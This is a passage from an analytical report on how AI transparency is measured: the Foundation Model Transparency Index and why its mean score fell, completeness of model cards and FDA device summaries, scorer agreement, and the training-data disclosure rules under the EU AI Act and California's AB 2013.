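| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
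| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition. The top three companies average 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask more questions because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights, yet they score in the bottom half.

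Companies disclosed least about the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. On average, they earned 15% of the available points in this area, compared with 25% for usage data and 26% for computing. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the requested information about the environmental impact of training. Twelve published some test results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. Just four companies published risk test results when they released their model.

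### How much did transparency fall?

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. The researchers announced the 2025 results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Transparency may have declined, as the title says, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of that decline.

About 11 points of the 17-point fall come from changes in which companies were scored, and about six from lower scores at the nine companies that appeared in both editions. Those nine averaged 55.3 in 2024, a little below the mean for all 14 companies, and 49.2 in 2025. The other five dropped out, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5, which pulled the 2025 mean down to 40.7.

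Even those six points are not a like-for-like comparison, because all nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team had to write the reports on Anthropic and Mistral in 2025. The average for the seven that wrote their own both times barely changed, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025, but IBM and Writer made large gains and the other five all fell, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29.

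The questions changed as well. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, because companies need to name only their five largest sources of data, or can say they lack the information. Wan and colleagues do not report how the 2025 answers would have scored under the old rules, so the net effect on the mean is unknown.

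Individual answers are better evidence that companies have withdrawn information. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it gave neither figure and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes. It also stopped reporting the size of its training data. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed nothing about its provider in 2025.

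These companies were describing newer models the second time, so they did not retract the old figures. A customer of AI21 Labs can still look up the energy used for the previous model, though that helps little in judging the current one. Some losses are also less serious than others. Meta lost a point because it no longer gave the number of chips it had used, but it reported a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours, which is more useful for estimating energy.

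The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Together with the missing answers, this is good evidence that several large developers have pulled back from disclosure. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to improve in the next edition because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data, but no new edition has come out to test the prediction.

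### The advantage of writing one's own report

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25, partly because a company can use its report to disclose information it had not published before. Outsiders searching the web will rarely find an organisation chart or a breakdown of training costs. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only company-written reports earned any points.

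Companies that volunteer to write their own reports may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this using the six indicators that depend on something public, where it should not matter who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so openness probably explains only part of the advantage.

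Writing its own report does not guarantee a company a high score. Excluding IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the companies that wrote their own reports average 36.5. Anthropic, which did not write one but responded to its draft scores, got 46.

The team may also miss information. For the six companies without reports of their own, it ran an AI agent alongside the human search. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 4 to make up to ten web searches per indicator, restricted to the company's own sites, and to read any PDFs it found. On an average of eight indicators per company, the agent missed information that people had found, but on 13 it found information that people had overlooked.

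About two-thirds of the extra information the agent found concerned what happens after release, where facts are often scattered across many documents. People did better on data and computing, which usually require a close reading of one or two long documents. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so the researchers reviewed everything it found, and they did all the scoring themselves. Much stronger models have appeared since, so current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

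The first edition had no such help. If people working alone missed something on 13 of every 100 indicators, the 2023 team probably did too, so the mean score of 37 was probably a little low.

The 2024 edition showed that companies will disclose new information when asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the 2023 questions but had companies write their own reports for the first time. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, and for three companies, new information accounted for about half of all their points. The reports mark new information answer by answer. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the 2024 report on Granite, has a line labeled "New disclosure?" under each answer.

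Much of the 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 therefore came from asking companies for information. Some of the new information was simple to give, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its data. A low score based on a web search can mean that a company had something to hide, or only that nobody had asked it. Information that a company publishes only in its index report may also never reach the people who need it, such as a buyer who reads only the model card.

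### The case for the index, and against it

The researchers hope that comparison with competitors will push companies to disclose more and that the results will help governments write better rules, as Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, argued in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Comparing editions of the index can also show when companies stop disclosing information, which nobody would notice from a single document.

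Some evidence supports the first argument. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security pledges to the White House had published nothing on how they protected their models' weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections, some of them for the first time in response to the index's question. A later section covers the harder question of whether the index has changed anything besides disclosure.

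Nathan Lambert (2023), an AI researcher, attacked the index within days of its first edition in a post titled *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. He recalled that a critic had likened the Stanford centre's first paper to "floating castles in the sky", and wrote that the criticism still felt warranted. The index's team later asked him to review the 2025 indicators.

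The index gives every indicator equal weight, which is a common worry about such indexes. Disclosing a list of changes between versions counts as much as disclosing the size of the training data, although all 13 companies published the list and only five gave the size. Different weights would not change the ranking much. Wan and colleagues also report each company's average across the 15 larger topics, which gives a topic with four indicators the same weight as one with 12. Amazon then moves just ahead of Google, and Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, but the top four companies stay in the same order.

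The choice of weights matters more to a reader with a specific concern. Anthropic is 14 points ahead of DeepSeek overall, but DeepSeek earned 44% of the points on computing, where Anthropic earned none. On risks, Anthropic earned 60% and DeepSeek 20%. A researcher studying energy use or a buyer worried about safety should use the topic scores instead of the total.

Companies can also raise their scores through effort, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A company with enough staff can answer 100 questions in the recommended format and contest its draft scores. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in the response round alone. Rewarding this effort is fair if it produces information that people can use, and some of it does, but it also means that a score partly measures how much a company cares about the index.

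Some companies object that disclosure would harm them. Google declined to give its computing figures, saying that competitors could combine them with other facts to work out its methods and that attackers might also benefit. Wan and colleagues reply that companies in the same market differ so widely that secrecy must be largely a choice. IBM's example supports this less than its score suggests. IBM puts the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at about $10 million, and Writer gives $7–8 million for its own. A company whose training run cost far more may have more to lose by explaining it. The reply is more convincing for matters such as data workers' pay, where it is difficult to see what a competitor would learn.

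IBM's high score also raises a question of independence, because the Stanford centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. The researchers disclose this and state that it did not affect the results. Google's score of 41 is some evidence against favouritism, and readers can check the published marks.

A high score does not mean a model is safe. IBM earned a point for publishing its results on seven kinds of risk, including violence and leaks of personal data. The results ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better, but IBM would have earned the same point if they had all been 0.2.

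## How complete are model cards, and do different scoring methods agree?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores 13 companies, but most AI models come from other developers, many of them small teams or individuals who upload their work to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The site hosts nearly three million models, so researchers studying how well they are documented have to take a sample or analyze the documentation with software. Their results can be as different as 99.6% and 19.5%, depending on the method.

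### Having a card and filling it in

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of the models on Hugging Face. Half of the 1.2 million cards had no more than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Popular models are more likely to have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 (99.6%) of the 500 most downloaded models.

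*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models in detail. Seventeen had code that a user could copy, but only 12 had anything on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. These developers seem to write cards mainly as instructions for running the model.

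The 19.5% comes from a larger survey of what developers disclose. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, scored 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, which turns a model's page into a machine-readable list of its licence, data and other parts. The tool then scores the list in five categories:

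category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × category weight

It adds up the categories and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identification | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model-card content | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
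| External links | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The points come to about 57, and deductions bring the average down to 54.3. Practically every model gets the first 28 points, and the tool itself fills in some of the required fields, such as the list's serial number and format version. The average therefore doesn't show that developers supply about half of what they should. Every model scored between 46.6 and 68.7, so the total reveals little about any of them. The model-card row is far more informative. For example, only 39% of the lists named a dataset.

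Even so, 19.5% is probably too low. The tool counts only the information it detects, and developers don't use standard headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documents they examined, including 97 for information about usage. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 of their records against the tool's own reports, so this check would not reveal anything the tool had missed in the cards.

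Mamirov and colleagues also rated 100 Hugging Face cards by content and found information on the model's architecture, computing requirements and test results in more than 90 of them. About 65 mentioned safety tests, often superficially, and about 20 covered how to interpret the model's decisions. The two studies' estimates of how much developers disclose differ widely, but both found that technical facts are common and information about risks is scarce.

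### Complete compared with what?

A completeness score also depends on the list of things a card should contain. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and checks ten model cards for each one. Together, five cards that earlier studies had praised met 13 of the 43 requirements, and five cards from trending models met 11. A requirement counted if just one of the five cards in a group met it, so a typical card would meet fewer.

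All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how to make the model's decisions understandable to users, or where, how and when the developer obtained and processed the training data.

But the original model card template from Mitchell and colleagues covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer who filled in every section perfectly would score 100% against the template and 47% against the guidelines. Some of the other requirements, such as a procedure for handling liability claims, are demanding for a student sharing a free model. The study covered only ten cards, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round, so it is better evidence of what good cards leave out than of how often cards in general leave those things out.

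### Summaries of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most of the AI medical devices it authorises. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including fairness, robustness (whether the device works in varied conditions) and explainability (whether it shows what led to a result). They excluded 586 and analysed the remaining 519.

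None of the 519 summaries had evidence on all six principles, and on average they had evidence on 1.5. Evidence of robustness appeared in 58% and of explainability in 3.5%. A quarter had no evidence on any principle. Salih and colleagues excluded the other 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence. Counting them raises the share with no evidence from 25% to 65%. The higher figure is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how likely a device's summary is to help.

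Definitions can change the result just as much. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 devices authorised in 2024. They report in the abstract that 15.5% had demographic data, but this figure counts only devices whose summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity. Including those that gave only patients' sex raises it to 45.8%. For 29% of devices, the summary gave two basic measures of a diagnostic test: the proportion of sick people it correctly flags and the proportion of healthy people it correctly clears.

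An earlier review of 692 devices authorised up to 2023 found that only 3.6% had reported on race, so reporting has improved. Salih and colleagues found that the share of summaries with evidence on fairness also rose, from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Over the same years, the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%, and the chance that a summary covered at least three principles hardly changed.

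These scores cover only what the public can read, and the FDA may have seen much more. Public documentation beyond the FDA's summaries can also be incomplete. In 2024, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, with results from 6% to 61%. All 14 products had documentation that specified their inputs and outputs, but only five had documentation that disclosed where the training data came from.

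### Scoring by language model

Reading hundreds of documents is slow and the results soon go out of date, so Mamirov and colleagues automated the work. For each item on their list, software searches the web for a model's documentation, including blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then separately label the information found as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label determines the points. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total.

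The list has eight sections, whose weights add up to 100%:

- safety evaluation, 25%
- critical risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, 20%
- model details, 15%
- data, 15%
- intended use, 10%
- inputs and outputs, 6%
- hardware, software and energy, 5%
- risk mitigations, 4%

Mamirov and colleagues chose these weights because they consider safety information the most important for oversight. That view is reasonable, but the choice of weights can change which model ranks first. The two heaviest of the eight sections carry 45% of the weight in the Atlas, but would carry 25% if all sections counted equally. Suppose model A's documents earn 80% of the points in those two sections and 50% in each of the other six, while model B's earn 40% in those two and 70% in each of the others. Model A would score higher under the Atlas weights, 63.5% to 56.5%, but model B would score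 higher under equal weights, 62.5% to 57.5%.

| | Atlas weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 50 = 63.5 | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5 |
| Model B | 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 70 = 56.5 | 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 70 = 62.5 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on the two safety sections passes one third. Nobody can prove that the right weight is 45% rather than 30%, so an evaluator should publish the section scores and say whether the ranking holds under other plausible weights. If it doesn't, it is more honest to report that A is better on safety and B on everything else than to rank them.

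The list also suits some models better than others. Across the 50 models, developers lost the most points for deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200. But the 50 include vision models, and the three labels don't include "not applicable" for a model that only classifies photographs and has no obvious way to deceive anyone.

### Why xAI scores about 80% and 14%

Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, a score of about 80%, among the highest of any company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published the same month, gave it 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest score.

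Different weights can explain only a little of the difference in scores. Raising xAI from 14% to 80% by changing the weights alone would require putting 80% of the index's weight on the 14 indicators that xAI satisfied.

Scope matters much more. Most of the index's questions concern what goes into a model and what happens after its release, such as data workers' pay, computing power and who uses the product. The Atlas has no items on pay or usage, and gives hardware, software and energy a combined weight of 5%. Its headings also partly follow what leading developers already publish. Mamirov and colleagues drew on documents from five of these developers when designing them, including xAI's model card for Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which fall in the Atlas's two most heavily weighted sections.

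The index is also stricter because it gives no partial credit. OpenAI's list of outside testers earned no point on the index but would probably count as at least "mentioned" in the Atlas.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated November 2025, but Wan and colleagues finalised the index's scores before October, so the scores could not reflect anything new in the card.

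Both scores could therefore be right, because xAI may publish a fair amount about its safety tests and very little about its data, labour and computing. But the score of 14 has better support, because two people scored each answer and the team published its reasons, whereas Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison of their scores with human ones. Neither score measures the quality of xAI's safety tests.

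### How often do scorers agree?

Scorers can disagree even when they use the same list. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two scorers give the same answer, but it can mislead when one answer is rare. Salih and colleagues found evidence of explainability in only 3.5% of 519 summaries, so someone who answered "no" for every summary without reading any would agree with the team 96.5% of the time.

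Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A rater who always answered "no" would get 0.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, provide a real case. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read FDA summaries and compared its answers with those of human annotators. One question was whether the manufacturer had tested the device prospectively, meaning in a study set up before the data came in. The percentages they report for 78 devices correspond to these counts:

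| | Human: yes | Human: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 23 | 5 |
| **Model: no** | 3 | 47 |

The model and the human agreed on 70 of the 78 devices, so p is 0.897. The model answered yes for 28 devices (35.9%) and the human for 26 (33.3%). If they had answered at random at those rates, both answers would have been yes 12.0% of the time and no 42.7% of the time, so c is 0.547.

kappa = (0.897 − 0.547) ÷ (1 − 0.547) = 0.77

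Li and colleagues deliberately included many prospective studies in this sample. In the full set of summaries, the model found them in only about 10%. If the model made errors at the same rates in the full set, percentage agreement would rise to 93%, but kappa would fall to about 0.66. Reporting only percentage agreement would therefore make the scoring look more reliable when the feature is rarer.

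Human scorers don't agree perfectly either. On the questions about how manufacturers tested their devices, two people agreed 91% of the time, while the model matched the human answer 82% to 90% of the time. On another set of questions, the figures were 86% and 80%. A language model is slightly worse than a second human at this work, but much cheaper. The index's two scorers agreed on 89% of answers. If each awarded about 31% of the points, the average before companies responded, kappa would be about 0.74.

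Scorers agree much less when they judge quality than when they answer factual questions. Zhang and colleagues had two doctoral students rate 100 model and dataset cards from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.44, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. Three language models rated the same cards, and their correlations with the students ranged from 0.09, which is close to no relationship, to 0.70.

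This matters for the Atlas, which asks its models to distinguish "detailed" from "mentioned". Taking a majority vote helps if the models make different mistakes. Three models that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they always made the same errors. Shared errors are a concern. Zhang and colleagues found that when three models drafted the same card, they agreed most closely on sections such as ethical considerations, largely because the sources contained little information and all three produced similar filler.

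### Cards written by language models

Developers can now have a language model write their documentation. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, most of them small or inexpensive, by giving them research papers and asking for a card on the model or dataset each paper introduced. They measured completeness against 2,541 reference cards and had three other language models rate the accuracy of a sample of 500.

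For dataset cards, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini both filled in 56% of the reference fields, but the judges gave Nemotron-Nano 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-5-Mini 4.1. For model cards, field counts and accuracy scores ranked Google's Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-Mini in opposite order. Gemma-3-27B filled in 73% of the fields and scored 4.0 for accuracy, while GPT-5-Mini filled in only 22% and scored 4.3.

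These ratings are rough because some of the judges agreed poorly with people. Language models also produced the reference cards, although the students rated these cards well above unedited drafts. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors, but the underlying problem is that an empty field prompts a model to answer even when the source contains no answer. Papers also describe rival models, and a careless writer can put a rival's figures in the card for the paper's own model. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their drafting models to ignore every model except the one the paper introduced.

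Suppose Tarn Software uses a language model to expand the model card for ShortlistAid, its CV-screening product. The new version adds the claim that applicants consented to the use of their CVs. The claim is plausible, but nobody at Tarn has checked whether it is true. Any scoring method based on completeness would still give the card a higher score, because the claim fills a gap that Tarn's critics had complained about.

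Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies may write documentation to raise their scores, but reply that their method gives less credit to superficial statements than to specific ones. This defence is weaker now that a language model can supply a date, a percentage and a description of the method in seconds, and another language model may well label the result "detailed".

A better safeguard is to credit only entries that cite a source the scorer can open. Zhang and colleagues similarly required a supporting quotation for each entry when producing their reference cards. Tarn's sentence about consent would fail this test because there would be nothing to quote.

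## What must a training-data disclosure contain to be useful?

Developers disclose less about their training data than about most other subjects. The European Union and California have both passed laws requiring developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Lawmakers hoped the summaries would help authors and artists, people worried about their personal data, and customers choosing between products. These readers need different information, and some need things a summary can't provide.

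### What the two laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. According to the law's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template for the summary in July 2025. Providers have had to complete it for new models since August 2025 and have until August 2027 for older ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models required* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down field by field.

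| Part of the template | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Who made the model, any model it builds on, and the size, languages, types of content and latest date of the training data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only that the provider has it and whether it is text, images, audio or video. For other private data, names if publicly known, otherwise a description |
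| 2.3 Scraped data | The names and behaviour of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, the types of website and the most relevant domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description |
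| 3. Data processing | How the provider respected limits on text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content |

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that people in California can use, including free products and anything released since the start of 2022. There are exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems, but none for small companies. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a developer must post a summary on its own website covering 12 topics:

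1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. what the data does for the system
3. how many data points there are, for which a range will do
4. what kinds of data they are
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
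10. when the developer collected them, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

AB 2013 is more direct than the EU template about copyrighted material and personal information, since developers must say whether their data contains either. The EU template requires much more disclosure about scraping. Its fixed fields also let readers compare two summaries line by line and notice blanks, whereas California lets developers cover the 12 topics in any form. Shen and colleagues note that California's privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format and that critics called them "functionally useless".

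California legislators weakened their bill's requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" after companies objected that the bill was vague and threatened their trade secrets.

### From a description to the data itself

Shen and colleagues sort data transparency into levels by what the recipient gets. These levels are separate from this reference's five evidence levels. The right-hand column shows how the transparency levels apply to Tarn Software, a fictional CV-screening firm.

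| Level of access | What the recipient gets | Example from Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's size, sources, contents and processing | "412,000 CVs from 2017 to 2024, with names removed" |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | An account of how the developer obtained the data, including consent, licences, vendors and workers' pay | The terms on which 38 employers handed over their applicants' CVs |
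| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular item is in the data | An applicant submits her CV and learns whether Tarn trained on it |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or samples from it | 2,000 of the CVs |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | All 412,000 CVs, with their labels |

Both laws require only descriptions of training data, but a precise description can still help people find out whether their work was used. If a summary names a public dataset and the version used, a novelist can download that version and search it for her book, which she couldn't do if the summary said only "publicly available data." Finding the book would suggest that the developer trained on it, although the developer may have filtered it out first.

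Membership access is difficult to provide. A short or common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, so finding it is weak evidence that a particular work was included. Shen and colleagues describe a US court order that let copyright owners inspect a developer's training data. Under such an order, an inspector who searched only for exact phrases from a book would miss a translation or paraphrase of it.

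The answer to a membership query can also be wrong. If Tarn tells an applicant that her CV is not in its data, she cannot check this herself, however specific the answer is. Only someone with access to all the data can confirm it.

### Which reader needs which level?

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between what a disclosure law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. They measure it by working out the least a company would have to disclose for each purpose.

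| Reader and purpose | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Copyright holder checking for her own work | Membership access |
| Customer avoiding products trained on personal data | Dataset information |
| Privacy regulator finding out what personal data a developer holds | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Individual checking for his own name or likeness | Membership access |
| Auditor judging whether the data represents the population | A large random sample, or full access |

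Copyright holders often can't tell from a disclosure whether a developer used their own work. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so almost any large collection of web pages contains protected material, and an illustrator learns very little when a developer admits to using some. The EU's list of domain names is more useful to a newspaper, which can look for its own address. An illustrator who posts on a large image-sharing site may learn from the list that the developer scraped the site, but not whether it took her drawings. Even if she knew that it had, whether the developer needed her permission would be a separate legal question.

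A privacy regulator can do more with a description, because it only has to decide whether to investigate. But Shen and colleagues expect that regulators could confirm the description only by getting the dataset itself or relying on complaints, for example from people whose details a model had revealed.

The bias auditor needs the most. If Tarn gives her 2,000 random CVs, she can estimate the share from women to within about 2.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But Tarn's model is less accurate for people with career gaps of over two years, according to its model card. If they make up 1% of applicants, her sample will contain about 20 of them, and her estimate of how often recruiters interviewed them could be off by 22 points either way. She would need a random sample of about 200,000 CVs, nearly half the dataset, to get 2,000 from this group. Tarn could pick out the career-gap CVs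 for her, but then she would be relying on Tarn to find them all.

She would also have to test the model, because a representative dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model. A developer can train a biased model on balanced data. It can also make up for a shortage of examples from one group by giving those examples more weight in training.

Giving everyone full access to Tarn's CVs would expose the applicants whom the disclosure is meant to protect. Tarn could give an auditor confidential access, but an applicant who wants a yes or no about her own CV would need a query service, and Shen and colleagues know of no policy that requires one. They think laws could close this gap by requiring more access, or researchers could close it by finding ways to verify claims while revealing less, such as inferring a model's training data from its behaviour.

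California's law has too many purposes. Legislators and supporters wanted it to inform consumers, reduce bias and false outputs, protect privacy and copyright, and warn workers about AI that might evaluate them. One high-level summary was unlikely to do all of this. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first choose a clear goal and accept that disclosure will not serve every goal, which seems right.

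The best defence of summaries is that they are only meant to be a start. Popular AI points out that a summary may give an illustrator a dataset source and a collection period. She can rule that dataset out if she drew her picture after collection ended. Otherwise, she has something to take to a lawyer, and a court can order a developer to hand over more than any summary contains.

Courts also have trouble establishing whether a disclosure is complete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the chance that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

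### Grades for five European documents

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for completed EU summaries in January 2026 and found four. They also graded a file Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, because the file's layout resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

They scored each document on 242 questions, which they call metrics, covering six dimensions of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a "transparency" score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards "usefulness". Each answer earns 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplied by the question's weight. For example, a list of the main scraped domains has a weight of 25, and the provider's name 5. Evaluators skip questions that don't apply.

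| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, unlabelled file) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the Apertus summary as the example for other providers to follow. It is a single document that follows the template closely and marks sections that don't apply instead of leaving them blank. SpeakLeash lost points for sending readers to research papers for details of its datasets. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

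Bria's A for usefulness is generous. Bria says it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than a yes and the type of media. Bria therefore scored 100% for transparency in all six sections on data sources and processing, but a photographer who suspects that an agency sold her pictures to Bria would learn almost nothing from the document. The fault lies with the template, since Bria completed it well.

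Hugging Face, by contrast, left out one field about synthetic data and put the information in the next field. It scored 0% for usefulness in that section, although a patient reader could still find it there.

The overall scores also depend on how the section scores are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the section scores, but the published figures don't match and seem to give more influence to sections with heavier weights. A plain average of the section scores for usefulness would lower SmolLM from 86% to 70% and raise Bielik from 71% to 83%, reversing their order. Apertus stays first and Phi-4 last under either method.

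Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from the biggest developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. The AI Office could not begin enforcement until August 2026, so the January search is weak evidence of what these companies publish now.

Training-data summaries are hard to find. Providers must publish them in the "same context" as the model, but there is no central register. Bria's was a file on Google Drive, linked from its compliance page. Blankvoort and colleagues maintain a public website of the summaries they have found, and propose an official portal for all of them. A portal would be a cheap improvement and would make missing summaries obvious.

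### Correct, according to whom?

One of the six dimensions is correctness, which Blankvoort and colleagues define as information that is "accurate, validated, and reliable". Its questions include whether the provider used all the crawlers it listed and whether it described its datasets accurately. But the assessment involved reading the summaries, and the paper describes no access to any provider's training data.

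A reader can catch some errors from the document alone, such as a wrong date format or a base model that contradicts the model card. Harder questions can't be checked this way. All four labelled summaries scored 100% for the correctness of their section on user data, apparently because the providers had answered that they used none, which an outsider can't confirm. An outsider also can't confirm whether the provider left out any large public dataset, which is a heavily weighted question under completeness.

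A low correctness score can also mislead, because a blank field scores zero, just as a false statement does. Phi-4 scored 5% for correctness on public datasets mostly because information was missing.

The two evaluators recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable, because one scored each document and then went through the scores with the other. Two people who score separately, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index team did, have more chances to disagree.

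"Correctness" here therefore means that two informed readers saw nothing wrong. The A+ is for a well-written document, and even the disclosures in the Apertus summary are only at level 2 on this reference's scale of evidence.

### Three Californian statements

By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements under AB 2013, and Shen and colleagues compared them.

OpenAI's short disclosure lists publicly available data, "data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Popular AI adds that the disclosure covers OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Most large developers could truthfully publish the same list. A customer comparing two OpenAI products could not tell from the disclosure which data went into which, so for any particular product it is evidence level 1.

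Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube. It says that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", although the law requires Google to say whether they do. Google does say that some of the datasets include personal information, but as with copyright, it doesn't say which products this applies to. This is also level 1.

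Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. It tries to cover every topic in the law and gives some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. An entry deserves level 2 if it is specific and identifies the models it applies to.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. They also note that a developer might prefer to be vague because a precise list of sources could invite copyright or privacy claims that cost far more than a breach of AB 2013. It is unclear whether a vague statement breaches the law, which requires a high-level summary but doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

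### xAI v. Bonta

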